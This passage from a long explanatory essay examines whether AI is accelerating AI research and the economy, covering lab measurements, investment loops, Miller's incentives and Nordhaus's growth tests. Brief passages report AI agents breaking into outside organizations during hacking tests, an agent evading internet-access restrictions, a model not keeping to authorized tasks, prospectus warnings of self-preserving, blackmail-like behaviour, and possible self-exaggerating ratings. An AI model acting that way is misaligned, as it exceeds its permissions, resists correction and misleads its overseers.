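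The score of 52 depends on how inefficient the original code was. If the original code had been four times as fast, the same finished program would have scored only 13. Anthropic therefore warns against treating the number as a speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all start with the same code. The human comparison covers at most a day's work, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

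Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in a week, whereas the agents closed 97 per cent. The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed all the experiments.

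This is more impressive than the coding task, but the agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. People also chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which shows the risk of relying on small experiments.

### Research without one

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

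Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers might judge a paper harshly if it approaches their question differently. But the questions were a fairer test than most, because the agents could not have memorized published answers. The results also fit Anthropic's description of Claude as able to match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but much worse at choosing goals.

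Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgement using 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. Each model was given the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the person's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's better in 64 per cent.

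These scores are inflated because Anthropic chose moments when the person could have done better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, the model won about 42 per cent of the 256 comparisons across both sets. Neither set was representative of ordinary research, so the improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the scores.

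Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research considerably even if it never developed good judgement. Major new ideas in AI are years apart, and in between, researchers mostly enlarge a system, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work. If it is 5 per cent and AI does the rest, research could go at most 20 times as fast, and only if experiments took no time and people chose equally well while directing 20 times as many projects.

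### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam points out that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's graph, but completed none of them fully autonomously.

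Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude consistently exaggerated its role, the 26 per cent would be too high, but the increase since February would still be evidence of progress. That evidence would be weaker if a newer model gave the same work higher ratings, or if Anthropic's staff had switched to projects that are easier to delegate.

Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster researchers work, because the index does not measure how much time Claude saves them. Suppose that before AI, the tasks Claude now leads took 26 per cent of researchers' time, the ones it collaborates on took 64 per cent, and the rest took 10 per cent. If the first group now took no human time but collaboration saved nothing, researchers would work about 1.4 times as fast. If collaboration also halved the time for the second group, they would work about 2.4 times as fast.

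### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

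The definition of an intern does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. If 70 per cent of the tasks had succeeded, for example, the agents would have completed fewer than 35 per cent on their own.

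OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. But running time includes time that agents spend on bad ideas. OpenAI also classified the agents' work and found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output.

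Naam argues that OpenAI's data show little recent improvement in what agents can do alone. Agents succeeded without help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80 per cent at a task length of about 15 minutes, both in July and over the first seven months of the year. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to achieve that rate on tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the tasks are not directly comparable, but a sixteenfold difference is a good reason not to assume that benchmark scores carry over to real research.

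His evidence that progress was flat is less convincing. OpenAI reported that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, though these rates could have improved with human help while unaided success stayed about the same. Researchers also gave agents more complex work as the year went on, and among tasks that take a person an hour, some can be much harder for an agent than others. Agent use also grew quickly, so if the seven-month figure pools all the tasks, most of them probably come from the later months, and July would naturally resemble the average.

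### Why faster work need not mean faster progress

Writing more code, finishing a set task sooner and improving AI models faster are different achievements. In a hypothetical ten-week research project, the researchers spend five weeks waiting for experiments.

| | Coding | Other human work | Waiting for experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
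| Coding is 8 times as fast | 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 8.25 |
| All human work is 4 times as fast | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Experiments are also twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

When researchers code eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.2 times as fast. Speeding up everything they do fourfold makes it 1.6 times as fast. Even then, completing more projects improves the models faster only if enough of the projects succeed and their results can be combined in one system.

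Both companies describe delays of this kind. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, and employees have more new ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had much more computing power than the year before, so it cannot credit the agents with the whole increase.

Chips seem to be in particularly short supply. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing allocated to training them fell by 59 per cent in a week. OpenAI moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing to other models. This suggests that it already had plenty of other research waiting to run, so AI agents that only proposed more experiments would have added to the queue.

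### Whether progress has become twice as fast

A better test is how quickly the models improve, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic uses a sustained doubling of the earlier pace as a threshold, which would mean making two years' progress in one. The acceleration has to be sustained because a single unusually good model can make a few months look exceptional. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety and testing document, that it had found no such acceleration.

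The twofold test avoids a mistake that METR identified in the February risk report, where Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A company could pass the test with people still directing every project. But a company would fail it if AI made progress only 1.5 times as fast, so failing doesn't show that AI has made little difference.

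The Epoch Capabilities Index is an outside check, because Epoch AI calculates it for models from many companies. The table uses Epoch's scores for four OpenAI models.

| Period | Change in score | Months | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 125.8 to 142.3 | 21 | 9 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 142.3 to 150 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 to 167 | 13 | 16 |

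The apparent acceleration in the last two rows depends heavily on individual scores. If GPT-5 had scored one point more, the rates would be 13 and 15. Epoch's estimates, which follow the best score from any company, are steadier. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, using data up to the start of September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

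Progress on the index therefore accelerated clearly in 2024 but only slightly, if at all, in 2026. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year after GPT-5, Astra would have scored about 180 instead of 167.

Staying on the trend might still have required more and more help from AI. A steady rise in the score already represents exponential growth in computing or efficiency. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may have prevented a slowdown. Larger research teams and more chips could also have prevented one, and the index can't separate these causes. The index also lags behind changes inside companies, because they use their newest models before releasing them.

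METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the index, because one company can speed up while the best score across the industry stays on trend. It doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's finding either, because METR's range included a speedup as low as 1.3 times.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and what share of their technical advances AI produces. These figures would be much closer to the quantities in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration than a count of merged code is. Their calibration suggests that companies have not yet met this condition.

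### The statement in Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that using AI to speed up its own research could make its models advance faster than its safety work, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The company filed the statement, which is the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, with the US securities regulator on 26 October.

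According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic went further in an amendment to its prospectus, saying that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. It had not found that any current model had passed the threshold, but was still evaluating the data. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public amendment to 2 November, and Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November.

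This is a warning about future models, not a measurement. Companies have a legal reason to list possible risks in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over any they leave out. Investors could also take the warning as good news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it.

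Another admission in the amended prospectus is more informative because it reflects badly on the company. UA.News reports that Anthropic has not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately and may fail to recognize one in time. Its September finding could therefore have missed an acceleration that had already begun. The finding also does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of a newer model that Anthropic released on 9 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

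Anthropic also told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering changes to its safety policy to preserve human control over that work. If it maintains that control, the pace of research will still depend partly on people, even after Claude can do the research without them.

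## Who would build self-improving machines, and who would pay

AI companies now ask investors to pay for machines that help improve machines. Some earlier sceptics of the singularity thought nobody would have a commercial reason to build such machines.

### Whether anyone wants a machine with aims of its own

The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross argued in June 2011 that much of what evolution gave people would be useless in a machine bought to do work. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces his essay. He reasoned that superintelligence would have to come by way of human-level AI, and that human intelligence grew out of the human body and its struggle to survive. Buyers, in his view, want software that can take a hint, but they don't want it to sleep, be lazy or have "motivations of its own". Stross didn't want a self-driving car to argue with him about the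 destination, or an abandoned program to sue him for maintenance.

He also saw an ethical obstacle. If conscious software had rights, switching it off might be murder, and governments might restrict research on it as they restrict research on human embryos. His fellow novelist Karl Schroeder had suggested avoiding this problem by building AI whose sense of self centres on the person it serves. Such a system would have no reason to make itself more intelligent. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted Stross's forecast of "increasingly solicitous machines" with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

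In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay he first wrote for Stross's blog, Naam agreed that a lack of incentives was holding back strong AI (AI with general, human-like intelligence). He said very little work was being done on it.

Stross was largely right about what customers want. Anthropic put its coding agent on general sale in May 2025, and promoted a new model that September for its ability to handle longer coding tasks. Customers pay for an agent that can work for hours on a goal they have set. But AI companies can also give an agent the goal of making the next model train faster, and they have strong reasons to do so, whether or not the agent wants to improve itself. Stross's argument gives a reason to doubt that a machine will decide on its own to start a feedback loop, but little reason to doubt that people will start one on purpose.

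Leaving out unwanted aims has also been harder than Stross assumed. The Arizona Daily Star reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "self-preserving behaviors" in its models, including some "resembling blackmail", though no customer asked for them. One of Stross's readers objected that some people, himself included, would build a machine with its own aims just because it sounded exciting.

### An investment that might make money worthless

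James Miller, an economist at Smith College, considered investors who do expect a runaway machine. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter of the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, he argues that a company with such investors would tend to behave in ways that are bad for society. He explains why in an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. In his account, a company that tries to build human-level AI either fails, makes its investors extremely rich, or sets off an intelligence explosion that destroys the value of money. Money could lose its value because everyone was dead, because nothing was scarce any more, or because the new world had no use for it.

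Miller compares the investors to people betting on whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. They should bet everything that it will miss, because if it hits, they will have no use for their winnings. Investors can likewise ignore every outcome in which money is worthless, since no other investment would have helped them either.

The table compares three ways of running a hypothetical company that would return $6 for every dollar invested if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

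| Research plan | Riches | Ordinary failure | Money loses its value | Expected return per dollar if money keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 90% | 0% | $0.60 |
| Riskier | 10% | 45% | 45% | $1.09 |
| Reckless | 10% | 0% | 90% | $6.00 |

The chance of riches stays the same. The investment looks better only because catastrophe has replaced ordinary failure, and share prices don't reflect catastrophes of that kind. Miller concludes that a company might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a safer design. It might still adopt the safer design if that also made ordinary failure less likely.

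Muehlhauser objected that investors can refuse to fund such a project. Miller answered that a self-interested investor considers only how much their own money changes the danger, and it changes it very little because the company can find the money elsewhere. If it can't, he argued, another company or a government that wants the technology for its military will do the work.

In a comment printed with the chapter, Hanson accepted its logic but thought it extreme to assume that one publicly traded company would build the whole system and remake the world overnight. He thought a privately held company would be more likely to take on such a project, since most are run by a controlling shareholder, who would care about outcomes that the share price does not reflect. Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a sudden explosion sufficiently unlikely.

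Anthropic combines Hanson's two kinds of company. It is selling shares to the public, but its seven co-founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", yet investors value the company at more than a trillion dollars. Miller's theory would predict this, but it might also be because most investors don't believe the warning.

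### How capability raises money

Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop that runs alongside the software loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue or investment, which buys the chips and data that make the next model more capable. Anthropic's accounts show this loop most clearly because the company had to publish them. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023. The table covers later periods, using figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and Kahawatungu's report. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

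| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That figure is misleading on its own because about $72 billion of it came from notes that convert into shares and from similar promises. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it had promised became more valuable, and accountants record that increase as a loss.

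Investors responded to growing capability and revenue even faster than customers did. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) lists Anthropic's funding rounds. In March 2025 the company raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion by selling a little under 6 per cent of its equity. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion, nearly 19 times as much, by selling a little under 7 per cent.

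Some of this money can return to the investor as sales. Amazon, for example, has committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic since 2023 and also became its main supplier of computing for training. Revenue from outside customers is better evidence that the investment can pay for itself, but Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue.

Anthropic's commitments are also far larger than its sales. Kahawatungu calculates that the computing contracts named in the prospectus total about $637 billion, and thezvi puts all commitments at roughly $800 billion. The smaller figure equals nearly 14 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. The contracts run for several years, so Anthropic can meet them if its sales keep growing quickly. Growth slowed in the third quarter, according to thezvi, who expects it to pick up again. The company also has about $131 billion in hand.

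Figures for annualized revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, are less reliable. Axios reported in late September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion, but OpenAI did not confirm the number. Reuters reported in August, citing a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That would mean sales of about $5.4 billion in a month, compared with an average of $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter. The Reuters figure is plausible, but the version of its prospectus that Anthropic filed in October left annualized revenue blank.

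### Adding money to the software loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides a general theory of such loops. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough.

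The mathematical version starts with a table, M, of how strongly each accumulating input (algorithms, chips and data) speeds up the growth of each of the others. The condition is ρ(M) > 1, where ρ(M) is the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly the inputs amplify one another when they all grow together. Cunningham and colleagues apply the theory to AI companies. In the notation of the software condition, (λ/β)sc > 1, their result is:

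(λ/β)sc + m(t + d) + mce/β > 1

The new letters are all percentage responses to a 1 per cent increase in something else:

- m is how much the money available rises with capability.
- t and d are how much capability rises with training computing and with data.
- e is how much faster discovery goes with more computing for experiments and for running AI researchers.

The first term is the software loop. The second covers money spent on bigger training runs and more data, which raise capability without any new algorithm. The third covers money spent on computing for research, which leads to better algorithms. Chips that a company buys with the proceeds of its AI no longer count as an outside input. If capability brings in no money, m is zero and only the software loop remains.

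Money can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of a single company. Cunningham and colleagues say the company version is plainly under way already, but they have not estimated the full condition. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which allows a rough calculation for companies. Over a year in which the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points, revenue grows by about 7.6 per cent per point. Each point requires about 15 per cent more training computing, so the second term is roughly 0.48, leaving out data. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and the return to research is 1, the third term adds 0.32.

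| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Software loop alone | With money, if capability caused all the revenue growth | With money, if it caused half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times, for all of research | 0.59 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 times, for all of research | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 times, for labour only | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 times, for labour only | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Money could therefore push the total past 1 even when the software loop is much too weak to sustain itself. The higher totals are probably overestimates, because much of the revenue came from customers who were slow to discover what AI could already do. The calculation also assumes that 1 per cent more money buys 1 per cent more chips, which is reasonable for one company but not when all companies bid for the same chips. And the index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, which would be surprising if the loops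 had been far above 1 throughout.

The feedback loop that depends on investment is slower than the software loop, because chips and buildings take longer to deliver than code. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for greater chip production. The loops it considers more likely to continue also need more money and time.

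So far investors have mostly paid in advance, based on what they expect AI to earn. *GATE* (2025), an earlier model in which economic growth feeds back into AI investment, has an option to model investors who are unsure how AI will develop and change their plans as they learn more. Those expectations can also fall. The Arizona Daily Star reports that by the time Anthropic filed, worries about debt and slow returns had led to a worldwide sell-off in technology shares. Some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

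### When spending has to slow

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, but their annual investment cannot keep growing by 77 per cent a year for long. Some of the money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since raised their plans. The table shows what would happen if the $725 billion total kept growing at that rate, assuming that world output is $120 trillion in 2026 (a round figure) and grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation.

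| Year | Investment by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 23% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 39% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 112% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from houses to power stations. By 2033 these four companies would need almost all of that investment, so growth of 77 per cent a year must end by the early 2030s. Faster economic growth would make little difference. If world output grew by 10 per cent a year instead of 5, the companies would need a quarter of it less than a year later than they otherwise would.

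Investors would probably stop well before that. If the equipment bought in 2030 lasted five years, its owners would have to earn $1.4 trillion a year from it, after running costs, to get their money back. Recovering the cost of the next year's purchases would take another $2.5 trillion a year. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that research "runs out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration. Shortages of chips and power could cause the slowdown sooner.

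Computing would keep growing even if spending slowed. Suppose each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing every year. If spending rises 77 per cent a year, the amount of computing bought grows about 2.5-fold a year. If spending rises only 5 per cent a year, in line with the economy, the amount still grows by 47 per cent. But the money loop would then contribute very little, and the software loop would have to supply most of any acceleration.

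### What a lead is worth

Investors in a new model need it to earn back its cost before competitors catch up. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as one estimate suggests, competitors can spend $1 billion on computing to match a model that took $3 billion to train a year earlier, even if chips get no cheaper. They can then charge less, and if one of them publishes its model for anyone to run, customers have much less reason to pay for the original.

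The best open models trail the best closed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability in September 2026. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its model, the leading open one. But many customers don't need the best model, so an open model can take business from the leaders while still several months behind. Even a six-month lead can be valuable, since Anthropic would take in about $23 billion in that time at its second-quarter rate, though it would then have to produce another lead.

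Falling prices can also raise revenue if customers use enough more. If the price of a task falls by two-thirds and customers buy five times as many tasks, spending on them rises by two-thirds. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, which charges mainly by use. Kahawatungu gives its net revenue retention as about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a study estimating that generative chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them. Investment that is good for society may therefore not look profitable enough to private investors.

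Rivalry, however, may keep companies investing even if the whole industry would earn more by slowing down, because a company that stops while competitors are close behind loses its existing customers. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its research. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Meta is seeking up to $95 billion in its largest share sale, and SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and other hardware.

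Governments may pay for work that private investors would abandon, especially if they think a foreign power would continue it. Miller expected them to do so because of the machines' military value. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But government support comes with conditions. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the administration moved to restrict the company's government business after it opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

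### Builders who chose to wait

Two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 despite financial and competitive pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during its own tests, halted outside evaluations of their hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

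On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

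These decisions delayed the companies and lost them sales while competitors were close behind, so they count against the view that a race leaves nobody free to stop. But each company was reacting to failures or risks in its own systems, and a company whose agents attack outsiders has commercial and legal reasons to stop them. The August pauses were also short, at two weeks.

A lasting slowdown would need the companies to act together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic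 will admit the evaluators whatever others do but will not slow down alone. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it now makes such a pause conditional on having a significant lead. It released its next models eight weeks after Amodei's essay.

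## Whether the whole economy would accelerate

Even if investors kept funding AI and models improved ever faster, the rest of the economy might speed up only a little. An industry contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its size. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, less than 0.05 per cent of world output. If that revenue doubled, the world economy would hardly change unless customers used what they bought to produce much more of everything else.

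Hanson makes a broader version of this point in IEEE Spectrum. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one can't transform the whole. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he concludes that only something that replaced human labour, or greatly improved it, could cause another jump in growth. Output growth would therefore depend on how much human work AI can replace, and the pace of AI research doesn't determine that.

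### Two routes from cheap computing to faster growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a revision of a 2015 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus examines whether such a jump is coming. He starts by observing that phones can't produce food, however much consumers love them. Cheaper computing could still speed up the whole economy, either through what people buy or through how businesses produce it.

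On the demand side, suppose an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and that productivity rises quickly in information and hardly at all in handicrafts. Information becomes much cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, people respond by spending a larger share of their money on information, and overall growth approaches the fast rate of the information sector. If it is below 1, they spend a smaller share on information, and growth falls towards the slow rate of handicrafts. Even in the first case, the economy can't outgrow its information sector, so this shift in spending could lead to a boom but not to growth that keeps accelerating.

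Nordhaus tested whether spending shifts toward the products whose prices fall fastest, which would speed up growth. He used American data on 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 per cent a year.

The supply-side route is more powerful. In Nordhaus's model, businesses produce output with labour and "information capital", which improves at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, businesses rely more and more on the improving capital, and its share of national income approaches 100 per cent. Output then rises in proportion to the quantity and quality of capital. Businesses reinvest part of that output in more capital, and the capital also improves every year, so the growth rate keeps rising.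 If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero and income per person eventually stops growing. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady. For example, if capital earned 40 per cent of income and improved by 10 per cent a year, output would grow by about 6.7 per cent a year with a constant workforce.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Once capital earns nearly all income, an economy growing at 20 per cent a year, half from better capital and half from more of it, would grow at about 37 per cent after ten years and 84 per cent after twenty. But output would still be finite at every date, as it is on Kurzweil's curve. Wages also rise faster and faster, although workers' share of income shrinks to almost nothing.

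*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore needs capital that can easily replace labour, but not machines that improve machines. Output could grow explosively without an intelligence explosion, and even if machines did rapidly improve themselves, the effect on output could be small.

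### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from the supply-side model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. For practical purposes, he defined the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | When growth would pass 20% if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (an elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 | No date |
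| Productivity growth rises | No: it peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970 | No date |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes: by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | No date |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly | More than a century away |
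| Industries that use computers show rapid gains that official figures for computers miss | No | No date |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". The version of his paper published in an economics journal (Nordhaus, 2021) reached the same conclusion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

Whether growth fades, stays steady or accelerates depends on whether the elasticity is below, at or above 1. This is the most important test but the least informative, because the data can't distinguish the elasticity from 1. The two dates are also uncertain because they come from extending straight-line trends. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital growth speeds up before the threshold is reached, so it would arrive sooner than a straight line suggests.

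Hanson gives a stronger reason to doubt that slow trends would provide a warning. He pictures tasks as a landscape, with the ones people do best on the highest ground, and machines as a sea that has been gradually covering the shore for centuries. If most human jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further rise could flood nearly all of them at once. Capital's share of income might drift upwards by half a percentage point a year until shortly before that happened. Nordhaus's tests are therefore good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin.

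### When essential tasks stay slow

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, reaches a similar result by dividing production into tasks. It starts from Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs four players, as it did in Mozart's time, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so a concert becomes more expensive relative to goods that factories produce ever more efficiently. Across a whole economy, the tasks that improve fastest become cheap and matter little, and most of the cost comes from tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

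Suppose an economy has two tasks, office work and care work, and each initially accounts for half of total costs. AI makes people 30 per cent more productive at office work each year, while their productivity at care work rises by 1 per cent a year. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, so cheaper office work can replace only a little care.

| Years from the start | Productivity in office work | Care work's share of costs | Total output | Growth per year |
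|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 15.5% |
| 10 | 14 | 78% | 2.7 | 7.4% |
| 20 | 190 | 93% | 4.2 | 3.2% |
| 40 | 36,000 | 99% | 5.9 | 1.2% |

After 40 years, office workers are 36,000 times as productive, but the economy is only about six times as large and grows almost as slowly as care work. Thorstad's ten-hour job also had a limit, but here the slow part limits growth gradually, so growth is fastest at the beginning. An observer in the first few years could easily mistake the boom for the start of a singularity.

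The result depends on the elasticity. If it were 2, people would replace care with office work whenever they could, and growth would reach 28 per cent a year after a decade. The result also depends on care work never being automated. Aghion and his co-authors show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, automation, which raises capital's share of income, can balance the cost disease, which lowers it, and growth stays steady. This would help explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode.

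One economic analysis of automation shows that the whole economy would accelerate if machines could do every task needed to produce goods. Growth would keep rising while output remained finite, much as in Nordhaus's model. If machines could also produce all the new ideas, output could become infinite at a finite date, as long as ideas did not become harder to find too quickly.

### AI that is good mainly at AI research

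AI also improves faster at work that computers can check, such as programming, than at work such as caregiving. Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of difference to separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for a self-sustaining loop doesn't include broad ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving itself while remaining mediocre at most other work.

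Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if they keep responding to better algorithms. Suppose the loop is strong enough that every 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.2 per cent. Suppose also that the same gain makes broad capabilities 0.5 per cent less responsive to further gains, perhaps because data about practical work is scarce. Each time efficiency doubles, the laboratory would then see efficiency's growth rate rise by about 15 per cent, but its customers would see the growth rate of broad capabilities fall by about 19 per cent.

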